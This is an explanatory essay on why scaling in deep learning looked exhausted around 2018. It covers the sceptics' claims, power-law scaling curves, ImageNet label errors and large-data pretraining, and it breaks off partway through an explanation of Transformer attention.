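# Why scaling looked exhausted in 2018, and how to read capability curves

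## What was said in 2018 and how returns to compute are measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. The program makes a prediction on an example, and an algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in artificial intelligence after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set a record with such a network on ImageNet, a test of naming the object in a photograph. Their network, AlexNet, ran on two graphics cards.

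For five years after that, models and compute grew together, and results in vision, speech, translation and game playing improved. Around 2018, a number of people in and near the field said that this was ending. Within two years, controlled experiments had shown that the error of language models fell smoothly as compute rose by many orders of magnitude. People have kept claiming that progress has flattened, most recently about the models of 2024 to 2026. To judge any of these claims, we need to know what its author thought had run out and what a normal curve of returns to compute looks like.

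### The claims

On 18 December 2017, François Chollet, a Google engineer and the author of the Keras neural-network library, said that on most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, quoted this at the start of *Deep Learning* (2018), a long critique which he began by asking whether the method was approaching a wall. He answered that it "may well be". In May 2018, Piekniewski (2018) announced in *AI winter is well on its way* that interest and funding were collapsing as they had in the 1970s. In December 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told Wired's Will Knight (2019) that the field was going to hit the wall and that "in many ways we already have".

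These four people were not saying the same thing. "Exhausted" can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each:

- Scores have stopped rising. New systems do no better, or barely better, on the tests that people use.
- Extra hardware is no use. With the data and the network designs to hand, a bigger model learns nothing more.
- Nobody can afford the extra hardware. The gains are still there, but the bill grows faster than any budget.
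- Scale will never supply some particular ability. Scores may go on rising for years and the ability will still be missing.

Chollet's claim was only about scores in areas where deep learning had already succeeded. He gave years but did not mention compute. "Diminishing returns" is a weaker phrase than it sounds, since returns can diminish from the start and still be worth having.

Piekniewski mixed several claims. Under the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale", he argued from a chart of training compute published by OpenAI that image classifiers had stopped improving and that more compute would help little without far more data. He relied even more on the troubles of self-driving cars. His evidence for a coming AI winter, a fall in enthusiasm and funding, was weak. Andrew Ng, one of deep learning's best-known promoters, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, papers had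 become more "evolutionary", and Google and Facebook seemed to him to be losing interest. But funding was rising. Wired reported from the NeurIPS conference in December 2019 that venture investment in AI and machine learning was nearly $40 billion in 2018, roughly twice the 2017 figure. Piekniewski compared the coming winter to a stock-market crash, almost certain to happen but impossible to date, which makes his thesis hard to refute and not much use as a forecast.

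In July 2019, Pesenti told a conference audience that "we still see gains with increase of compute" (VentureBeat, 2019). He worried about the cost, but he never said that scaling had stopped working. Five months later he told Knight that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. A single experiment might cost seven figures at the time, and nobody could afford nine or ten.

This claim is the easiest of the four to check because it is the only one with a number in it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said leading companies were then training models at a scale of $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. Pesenti was therefore wrong about the ceiling, but he was right that costs would not keep growing tenfold every year. At that rate, $1 million in 2019 would have become $100 billion by 2024,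 whereas growth from $1 million to $1 billion over those five years is about fourfold a year.

Marcus listed ten objections to deep learning. He wrote that it needs too much data, transfers poorly to changed conditions, and has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. He also wrote that it struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states, is opaque, makes little use of prior knowledge, does not separate causation from correlation, presumes a stable world, is easy to fool, and is hard to do dependable engineering with. Hardly any of this concerns the return on compute. Most of the objections are that deep learning lacks some ability, and a curve of falling average error cannot settle them, because a system could keep improving on average and still lack that ability.

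Marcus thought many of the ten problems had one root, which was that networks fill in between their training examples and cannot go beyond them. His evidence included an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. They learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen before, but when given 15, they returned 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in that place. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus saw the same weakness in more recent systems. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

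The copying experiment shows that size alone may fail to make up for a gap in the data. Widening the data until few tasks lie outside them could still close that gap, and Marcus partly conceded this. He wrote that with infinite data and infinite computing resources, there might be little need for any other technique, but he doubted that anyone could get near enough to that in practice, above all in language. The people who believed in scale thought that one could. Their disagreement was empirical, and the two sides were closer on the facts about learning than their tone suggested. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models still generalise "dramatically worse than people". Amodei, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), called it a genuine puzzle that models need trillions of words when people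 do not, and guessed that it probably does not matter. The objection that models need too much data has therefore held up for eight years, during which the models kept improving.

### Who believed the opposite

The best-known statement of the other view is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published on 13 March 2019. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Search combined with learning by self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. Statistical models with little knowledge of phonetics came to dominate speech recognition, and networks that learned their own features came to dominate computer vision.

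Sutton also explained why researchers keep being surprised. The cost of computation falls exponentially but looks constant over a single project, and with fixed compute, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in knowledge of the problem. This helps immediately, but progress later plateaus, and a cruder method using far more compute overtakes it. If he is right, a plateau is often evidence about the limits of a method and only weak evidence about what more compute could do.

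Sutton didn't estimate how quickly performance improves with compute. His thesis is about which kind of method wins, and it could be true even if each extra dollar of compute brought very little improvement. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticized the thesis over the resources such methods need. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he pointed out that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, build in the human knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and that people still choose the architecture and assemble the training data. He added that Moore's law was slowing, that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts while a brain needs 20. This is largely Pesenti's complaint, with electricity and human labour added. Brooks may well have been right about chips, but a thousandfold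 rise in spending supplied much of the growth in compute that he thought would have to come from cheaper chips.

A few people inside the laboratories had begun betting on scale earlier. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that at the Chinese company Baidu, from late 2014, he made speech-recognition networks larger, gave them more data and trained them longer, and they kept getting better. He did not measure the improvement precisely, and when he heard experts argue against scaling, he thought they were probably right. Later, at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it named seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, their quality and breadth, training time, an objective that can absorb ever more effort, and two points about keeping the numbers stable during training. He thought clever new techniques were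 of minor importance. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever recalled having "a very strong belief that bigger is better".

These are the recollections of people who turned out to be right, and the dates are inconsistent. Amodei places his document in 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out", but OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of its series of language models, in June 2018. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the results of GPT-1 convinced him about language, but he told a16z, an investment firm, that it was GPT-2, in 2019. Few people believed in scaling then, and at least one of them was less sure than the story now suggests. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his view in 2019 was "a 50/50 thing", at least on the larger question of whether scaling would lead to very powerful AI, and he stressed at the Council on Foreign Relations how unlikely the whole idea had seemed.

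### How common the doubt was

There seems to be no poll of the field from 2018. The nearest substitute is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which surveyed natural language processing researchers in May and June 2022, two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaling up existing techniques with the compute and data available this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. About 30% expected funding and jobs to fall by at least half within ten years.

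Opinion is unlikely to have been friendlier to scaling in 2018, before most of the evidence existed. But the survey asked whether scaling would be sufficient, so a respondent could answer no and still expect every increase in compute to help. The result is good evidence that most specialists shared Marcus's view that scaling alone would not be enough, but it is not evidence that they thought scaling had stopped helping.

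The other accounts are impressionistic. After a two-day workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Science in March 2019, Brooks reported "something of a backlash" against Sutton's view. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described Google Brain and DeepMind, the two research laboratories with the most hardware, as unconvinced, and noted that five months after GPT-3 nobody else had built a model a tenth of its size. Gwern had also expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued in GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

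Sutskever argues instead that most researchers overlooked scaling because they had never run an experiment that could reveal its benefits. He said in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022) that academics found building datasets dull, so they used established ones and competed for better scores. A larger network has more parameters to fit from the data, so it gains little or nothing on a fixed dataset, and anyone who tries one will reasonably conclude that size is not worth the trouble. Amodei made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, comparing training to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are network size, training time and data. If you add more of only one, the reaction stops when the others run out.

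Sutskever now calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tinkered in the hope of finding something interesting. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the case for scaling became clear to everyone only with the scaling laws and GPT-3. Given the survey, "everyone" is too strong, but his account otherwise fits the evidence. Most researchers probably doubted that scale would be enough. A smaller group held the narrower belief that more compute had already stopped improving results, and much of the field was busy with other questions.

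### Loss, power laws and the shape of the curve

Measuring returns to compute requires an error metric that does not depend on any one test. For language models, that metric is the loss. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on one token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Its overall loss is the average over a long text it has not seen before. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. Perplexity is easier to picture. A loss of 2.3 nats is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

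A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss. The simplest version uses compute alone:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the removable part, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as C grows. The term A·C^(−α) is a power law, so multiplying C by a fixed factor shrinks the term by a fixed proportion, whatever the starting value of C.

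Take E = 0 and α = 0.05. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.891, a cut of 10.9%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million. If a model starts at a loss of 4 nats, the curve runs like this:

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 35.3 |
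| 100 | 3.18 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 17.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 7.4 |

On a linear compute axis one metre wide, the point for 100,000 sits ten centimetres from the left edge, and by then the loss has dropped from 4.00 to 2.25. The remaining ninety centimetres cover the drop from 2.25 to 2.00, which makes the method look exhausted near the left edge. When both axes are logarithmic, so that every tenfold step takes up the same distance, the same seven points lie on a straight line.

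The linear and logarithmic plots are both correct. The linear plot shows how much improvement the next unit of compute brings, which, with an exponent this small, shrinks from the very beginning. The logarithmic plot is better for checking whether the relation itself has changed, since a change would appear as a bend. But it can make readers too optimistic, because each step to the right looks as easy as the one before yet takes ten times as much compute, so the problem that worried Pesenti doesn't show.

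The exponent in the example is close to a real one. Gwern gives the fitted curve for GPT-3 as 2.57·C^(−0.048), with no irreducible term and with C in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats. A thousand times more compute would reduce the loss by 28%, to 1.24. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 cut it by about a quarter. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved it, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2.

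Whether a cut in loss of a quarter, or of 3.4%, is worth the compute depends on what the model learned in making it. Gwern's example is a model that picks "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet it adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the average loss. Networks learn the common patterns first. The remaining ones, such as keeping track of which characters in a story are dead, are rare, so they have little effect on the average even when they matter a great deal to a reader. This is a plausible argument for caring about small improvements, but it doesn't establish how much ability a given cut in loss adds. Gwern asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring and said nobody seemed to know.

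When the irreducible loss E is above zero, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by a smaller percentage than the last. If E is 1.5 and the model starts at 4.00 as before, 2.5 nats are removable. The first tenfold increase still removes 10.9% of the removable part, but that is only 6.8% of the total. After a millionfold increase the total is 2.75, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by 4.9%. On logarithmic axes the points bend slowly towards 1.5 even though α is constant. Subtracting E from every point makes the line straight again.

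Nobody can observe E directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting the curve. Over a short range of compute, a curve with a small α and no floor can look almost the same as one with a larger α and a floor not far below the data, yet the two give very different forecasts for the next thousandfold increase. Test scores have a similar problem, because wrong labels in a test put a floor under the measured error rate, and a model can come close to that floor with much left to learn.

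## Image recognition: a benchmark with little room left

Chollet dated the diminishing returns in vision to 2016 and 2017. Those were also the last two years of the ImageNet contest, which had been the field's main benchmark since AlexNet won it in 2012. By then the winning scores had levelled off.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. The contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. Everyone trained on the same photographs, and the organisers scored every entry on the same 100,000 others. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label. The stricter top-1 error allows one guess.

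The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error of 28.2% for the first contest, in 2010, before deep learning arrived, and 16.4% for AlexNet. GoogLeNet won in 2014, ResNet in 2015 and SENet in 2017. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives a rounded figure for 2013. The table gives two measures of each improvement.

| Contest | Winning top-5 error | Fall since the row above, in points | Share of the errors removed |
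|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | | |
| 2013 | about 11% | 5.4 | 33% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 4.3 | 39% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 | 37% |

The winning error rate fell by 9.7 percentage points in the two years to 2014, but by only 1.3 points in the two years to 2017. Progress was still fast as a share of the remaining errors. The rate fell from 3.57% to 2.25%, which on 100,000 photographs means 2,250 mistakes instead of 3,570, a reduction of 37%.

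Percentage points are the right unit for someone who cares about the number of mistakes. The share of errors removed is better for judging whether methods are still improving, because a program with an error rate of 3.57% cannot gain more than 3.57 points. But the 37% reduction took two years, or about 21% a year, compared with 33% to 47% in each of the three years before. Progress had slowed on both measures but had not stopped.

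Even the share understates the improvement if some errors can't be removed. If wrong labels accounted for 1.5 points of the error, for example, the removable part fell from 2.07 points to 0.75, a cut of 64%. The 1.5 is hypothetical, but it shows how much the interpretation of the last row depends on label quality.

The contest also looked finished because the winners had passed the usual estimate of human error, 5.1%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the paper that describes the contest, took that number from one annotator who had trained for the task. A second annotator, on a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong. The paper also estimated that an "optimistic" human might reach 2.4%, about the same as SENet's final error. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%, but warned that this did not make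 machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

After the contest ended, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels are public. This measure seemed to leave much more room for improvement, since the best single network in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the paper behind the last winning entry, still had a top-1 error of 18.68%. But top-1 accuracy is far more sensitive to bad labels. If a photograph shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, a program with five guesses can name all three, while a program with one guess has to match the labeller's choice.

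ImageNet's makers collected labels by searching the web for pictures of a category and then asking people whether that category was present. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems this caused. Each photograph gets only one label, even if it shows several objects. A label can look acceptable until someone sees the alternatives, as when an image labeled "quill" turns out to show a feather boa. And some pairs of categories are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

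Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong. They used a trained network to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation photographs as having doubtful labels, then showed each flagged photograph to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. For 1,428 of these, a majority preferred the network's suggested label. For another 597, a majority said both labels applied.

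This method misses any bad label that the network did not flag. When experts checked a sample of 1,000 unflagged photographs, they found problems with the labels of 16%, which would bring the total close to 20%. In over half of those cases, both the given label and the alternative were correct. So 20% is a fair estimate of how often the single label is inadequate, but it overstates how many labels are plainly false.

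Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the mistakes a very good model still made. Their model had 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They tested it on 20,000 validation photographs for which experts had earlier recorded several acceptable labels where needed, and it made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all. In 298 cases, or 44%, the panel found that the model was right, the original label was wrong, or the matter was unclear. The title refers to one of these photographs, where the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel".

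That left 378 mistakes. The panel called 155 of them major, meaning the answer would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the categories. In one, the model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. After the correction, the model's accuracy on these photographs was 97.9%.

The top-1 error fell from about 10% to about 2% once the model got credit for every acceptable answer, and fewer than half of the remaining mistakes were serious. This procedure favours the model, because the panel rechecked only the answers marked wrong and so could hardly catch wrong answers that had been marked right. Still, the correction is so large that by 2022 most of the measured top-1 error almost certainly came from the test rather than the model. On a subset of 1,000 photographs, the model scored 97.8% and the best human expert 97.4%. The human was still ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.1%,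 but behind on animals and other organisms.

### Whether the gains were real

For years, researchers had compared network designs on the same 50,000 photographs and kept whichever scored best. They might have been choosing designs that suited the quirks of those photographs, in which case some of the apparent progress since 2012 would not be real.

Recht and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the test set. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of many of the originals, from about the same years, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. They drew 10,000 of these photographs, matching the old ones in how often workers agreed that the category was present. Then they ran dozens of existing models on the new set, from methods older than AlexNet to the best of 2018.

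Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy for the networks in wide use. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If researchers had been fitting the old photographs, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues concluded that the gains were real and showed no diminishing returns.

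The general drop seems to have come from the photographs themselves. When the new test set used the candidates that workers had agreed on most often, accuracy rose to about 2 points above the original test. Small decisions about which photographs count as good examples moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as all the progress in convolutional networks after AlexNet. This is a reason for caution about the absolute scores, including the comparison with humans. It doesn't affect the finding about progress, which rests on comparing models on the same photographs.

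A year later, Beyer and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They kept the old photographs but replaced the labels. Nineteen models proposed candidate labels, and where any model disagreed with the original label, five people judged which candidates were present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and a model's top guess counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

For the weaker half of the models they tested, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 for the stronger half. Part of that drop could be because gains measured in points always shrink near a ceiling, but the link also weakens when progress is measured as the percentage reduction in error. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, one of the 2015 networks, error fell by 50% on the original labels and 59% on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to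 the best single model of 2020, it fell by 47% on the original labels and 38% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues used new photographs but labelled them in the old way, so a network that had learned the labellers' habits would keep that advantage. Beyer and colleagues removed that advantage. Their clearest example is the category "desktop computer". Most such photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model choosing at random among the correct answers would match the original label 29.9% of the time. The best models matched it 71.1% of the time. They had learned which object an ImageNet labeller would name, a real pattern, but of no use outside ImageNet.

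By 2020, two models also matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did, at 90.5% against 90.0%. After that, accuracy on the original labels was no longer a reliable way to tell a better model from a worse one.

Northcutt and colleagues went further and argued that large models may be worse where labels are bad. Correcting the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole test, but on the wrongly labelled photographs alone, the top model fell to 29th and the weakest, the small ResNet-18, came first. The study's design probably exaggerates this effect, because a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels, which gives an advantage to networks that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself rose to second.

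### More photographs

All these studies concern a fixed set of photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the training set had stayed the same size while networks and graphics cards grew. A network with 101 layers was still trained on the same million or so photographs as AlexNet.

Their group at Google had a private collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labeled the images using web signals, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained a network on this collection and then trained it further on ImageNet, which is called pretraining and fine-tuning. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. On COCO, a test in which a program must also locate each object, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7.

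They also trained on 10, 30 and 100 million of the images, and found that object detection performance grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought about the same gain. Each additional image helped less from the start, but the gains showed no sign of ending at 300 million. The larger network also gained more. On COCO, training on the larger collection improved a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and a 152-layer network by 3 points.

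That dependence may explain why an earlier team saw performance level off when training on 100 million Flickr photographs. Sun and colleagues suggested that the labels were noisier but, more importantly, that the networks were too small to benefit. They wrote that models in the field "seem to be plateauing" while more data could still help, and that ImageNet was no longer large enough to make use of a big network's parameters.

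A sceptic of scaling could reasonably have cited the gain of 1.7 points, which was small for some 250 times as many photographs. Sun and colleagues warned that the figure was probably too low, because they had taken their training settings from work on a million images and had enough computing time for only four passes through the data, which took two months on 50 graphics processors.

In May 2018, the month Piekniewski announced the AI winter, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) used ten times as many images in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. At Facebook, they trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs, with no hand-cleaning of the labels. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared them with networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

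| Parameters | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet only | Top-1 accuracy after 940 million Instagram photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 193 million | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| 466 million | no meaningful gain | 85.1% |
| 829 million | no meaningful gain | 85.4% |

The networks are the same in both columns, but results level off in the middle column and keep improving in the right-hand one. With ImageNet alone, quadrupling the size of the network achieved nothing. When the networks were also trained on Instagram images, the same increase removed about 8% of the remaining errors. The previous record was about 82.7%, set by a network with a layout optimised by computer search.

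Mahajan and colleagues thought their networks were still too small for billions of photographs, so larger ones should do better. But they also found that the choice of hashtags mattered at least as much as the number of images, and suggested that work on choosing them might be "much more fruitful" than further scaling. Between 1 and 3.5 billion photographs, the gains fell below the logarithmic trend, even on tests with plenty of room for improvement. The Instagram networks were also slightly worse at locating the parts of a human body, scoring 65.3% against 67.0%.

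Their experiment also showed that a test can hide differences between networks when scores are already near the maximum. They compared networks trained on 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories with networks trained on a more varied set of 17,000. The two groups scored about the same on the standard 1,000 categories, but on a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, the networks trained on the larger set scored about 7 points higher.

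### Flat curves in Big Transfer

At the end of 2019, a Google team returned to the 300 million images and trained on them for longer. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained one 928-million-parameter design on three collections of images. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 81.3% after training on the contest's 1.28 million photographs, 85.4% after the full ImageNet's 14.2 million, and 87.5% after the 300 million.

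Two years earlier, a network trained on the same 300 million images had reached 79.2%. The new network was much larger and went through the data forty times instead of four, and the team also changed other details, such as the image resolution. Sun and colleagues had been right that their result understated the value of the data.

Kolesnikov and colleagues also recorded several ways in which a competent laboratory could have concluded that more data was useless:

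- With a small network, it sometimes was. Their 50-layer model could do worse after 300 million images than after 14 million.
- With the usual amount of training, the larger public dataset made results worse. The benefit appeared only when they trained three to ten times longer.
- One network's error on the 300 million images looked flat after eight weeks of graphics-processor time. After eight months' worth, the improvement was plain.
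- A setting that made early training look faster led to a worse network in the end.

Each curve was accurate, but the obvious reading of it was wrong because something other than the quantity on the horizontal axis was limiting the network. Sutskever and Amodei had made this argument from memory, and here measurements supported it.

The amount of data even changed which architecture was best. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which is the built-in human knowledge that Brooks had pointed to. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) tested a design with much less built-in knowledge. The design cuts each image into small square patches and feeds them as a sequence to a transformer, the kind of network that had become dominant in language processing. A transformer learns from the data which parts of its input to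 relate to which others.

*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that this Vision Transformer scored a few points below convolutional networks of the same size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. After pretraining on 14 million or 300 million images, it equalled or beat the best of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that it also needed substantially less compute to train. A researcher who compared the two designs on ImageNet alone would have rejected the one that gained more from scale. This supports Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps early and holds a method back later. The support is weaker than it may seem, because the design with built-in knowledge was better for anyone with only a million photographs.

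### What the sceptics had right

Making convolutional networks larger improved accuracy little when they were trained only on ImageNet's own photographs. Mahajan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near 79.6% as the network grew from 193 million to 829 million parameters. Big Transfer's network, with 928 million parameters, reached 81.3% with the same training photographs, about the same as SENet's best single network in 2017. Better architectures did somewhat better, reaching 82.9% in 2018. Piekniewski's claim that vision architectures had saturated is close to correct if it means that larger networks had stopped improving accuracy with those photographs.

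Chollet's remark about diminishing returns also holds up as a description of the scores. He also had experience with larger datasets. Sun and colleagues credit one of his earlier papers with expanding the collection that became their 300 million images.

Most researchers also lacked access to the larger datasets that led past the plateau. Google did not release its images. Mahajan and colleagues admitted that nobody outside Facebook could repeat their experiment, because other groups could not know which photographs they had used or download them in bulk. The 14 million photographs of the full ImageNet were public, but Kolesnikov and colleagues observed that the research community had mostly overlooked them. Treating a limit of one dataset as a limit of deep learning was a mistake, but few people in 2018 had the means to discover that.

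### Where ImageNet stands now

ImageNet top-1 accuracy remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition and appears in virtually every recent paper on vision architectures, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The top scores have hardly moved since 2022. Vasudevan and colleagues listed a model with 91.0% that year, and the highest score in the 2026 paper's comparison is 91.3%, from a model called EVA-02.

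Flaws in the benchmark's labels are a good explanation for why accuracy stopped at about 91%. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck the validation photographs, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. This includes the labels on the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show more than one category.

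The original label is acceptable for 43,964 of the 48,114 photographs that have a valid category, or 91.4%. A program that always named something in the picture could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels, and it would score less if it sometimes named a different object from the labeller. EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the same photographs, so it has almost certainly learned the labellers' habits and some of their mistakes. It does no better on the new labels, scoring 91.4%, although a perfect program would score 100% on them.

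General-purpose models, which were not trained specifically to imitate these labels, do badly on the old test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 72.5%, below the 76.1% that Beyer and colleagues recorded for the 2015 design ResNet-50. GPT-5.4 gains 5 points with the corrected labels but is still well behind EVA-02. On the mislabeled photographs that show a single category, however, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%.

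## Recurrent language models: an architecture that stopped gaining

ImageNet scores flattened near a limit set by the test's labels. Scores on the most widely used test of language modelling still had plenty of room to improve in 2017, yet larger networks hardly did better. One reason was again a small, fixed dataset. The other was that most leading language models of the time were recurrent, and the standard recurrent design gains less from extra compute than the design that replaced it.

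### How an LSTM reads text

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. The usual kind in 2017 was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Suppose an LSTM is working through "The keys on the kitchen table are". At each word it goes through the same steps:

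1. It looks up a vector for the word, a list of numbers fixed during training.
2. From this vector and its own output at the previous word, it calculates some new content and three sets of "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies its old memory by the forget gates and the new content by the input gates, then adds the two to get its updated memory.
4. It multiplies the updated memory by the output gates to get its output for this word.
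5. It compares this output with a vector for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next word.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

Here c is the memory, h the output and g the new content at word t, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. Tanh keeps values between −1 and 1. Each number in the memory has its own gates, so the network can preserve one and replace another. If one number records that the subject is plural, a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 will keep it nearly unchanged through "on the kitchen table", and the network can then predict "are".

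A recurrent network's memory is the same length after ten words as after ten thousand. It has to hold everything the network will use from the earlier text, so in a long text new content displaces old.

The other difficulty is speed. The gates at each word depend on the output at the word before, so the network cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many calculations the hardware can do at once. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. An LSTM can use this capacity by processing many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many long texts will fit.

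### Attention in the Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the recurrence. Earlier networks had used attention alongside recurrence, but the Transformer uses only attention to move information between words.

A Transformer keeps a separate vector for every token in the text. In each layer, it calculates three new vectors from each of these, called a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position i, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token j up to that point, which gives a score for each pair. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values:

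weight(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens up to i)

new content(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) · v(j)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In the example, the query at "table" might closely match the key at "keys", so most of the new content would come from "keys", and the network could use it to predict "are". This takes one step whether "keys" is five tokens back or five hundred. Every earlier token is still available, so the network doesn't have to select in advance what to keep.

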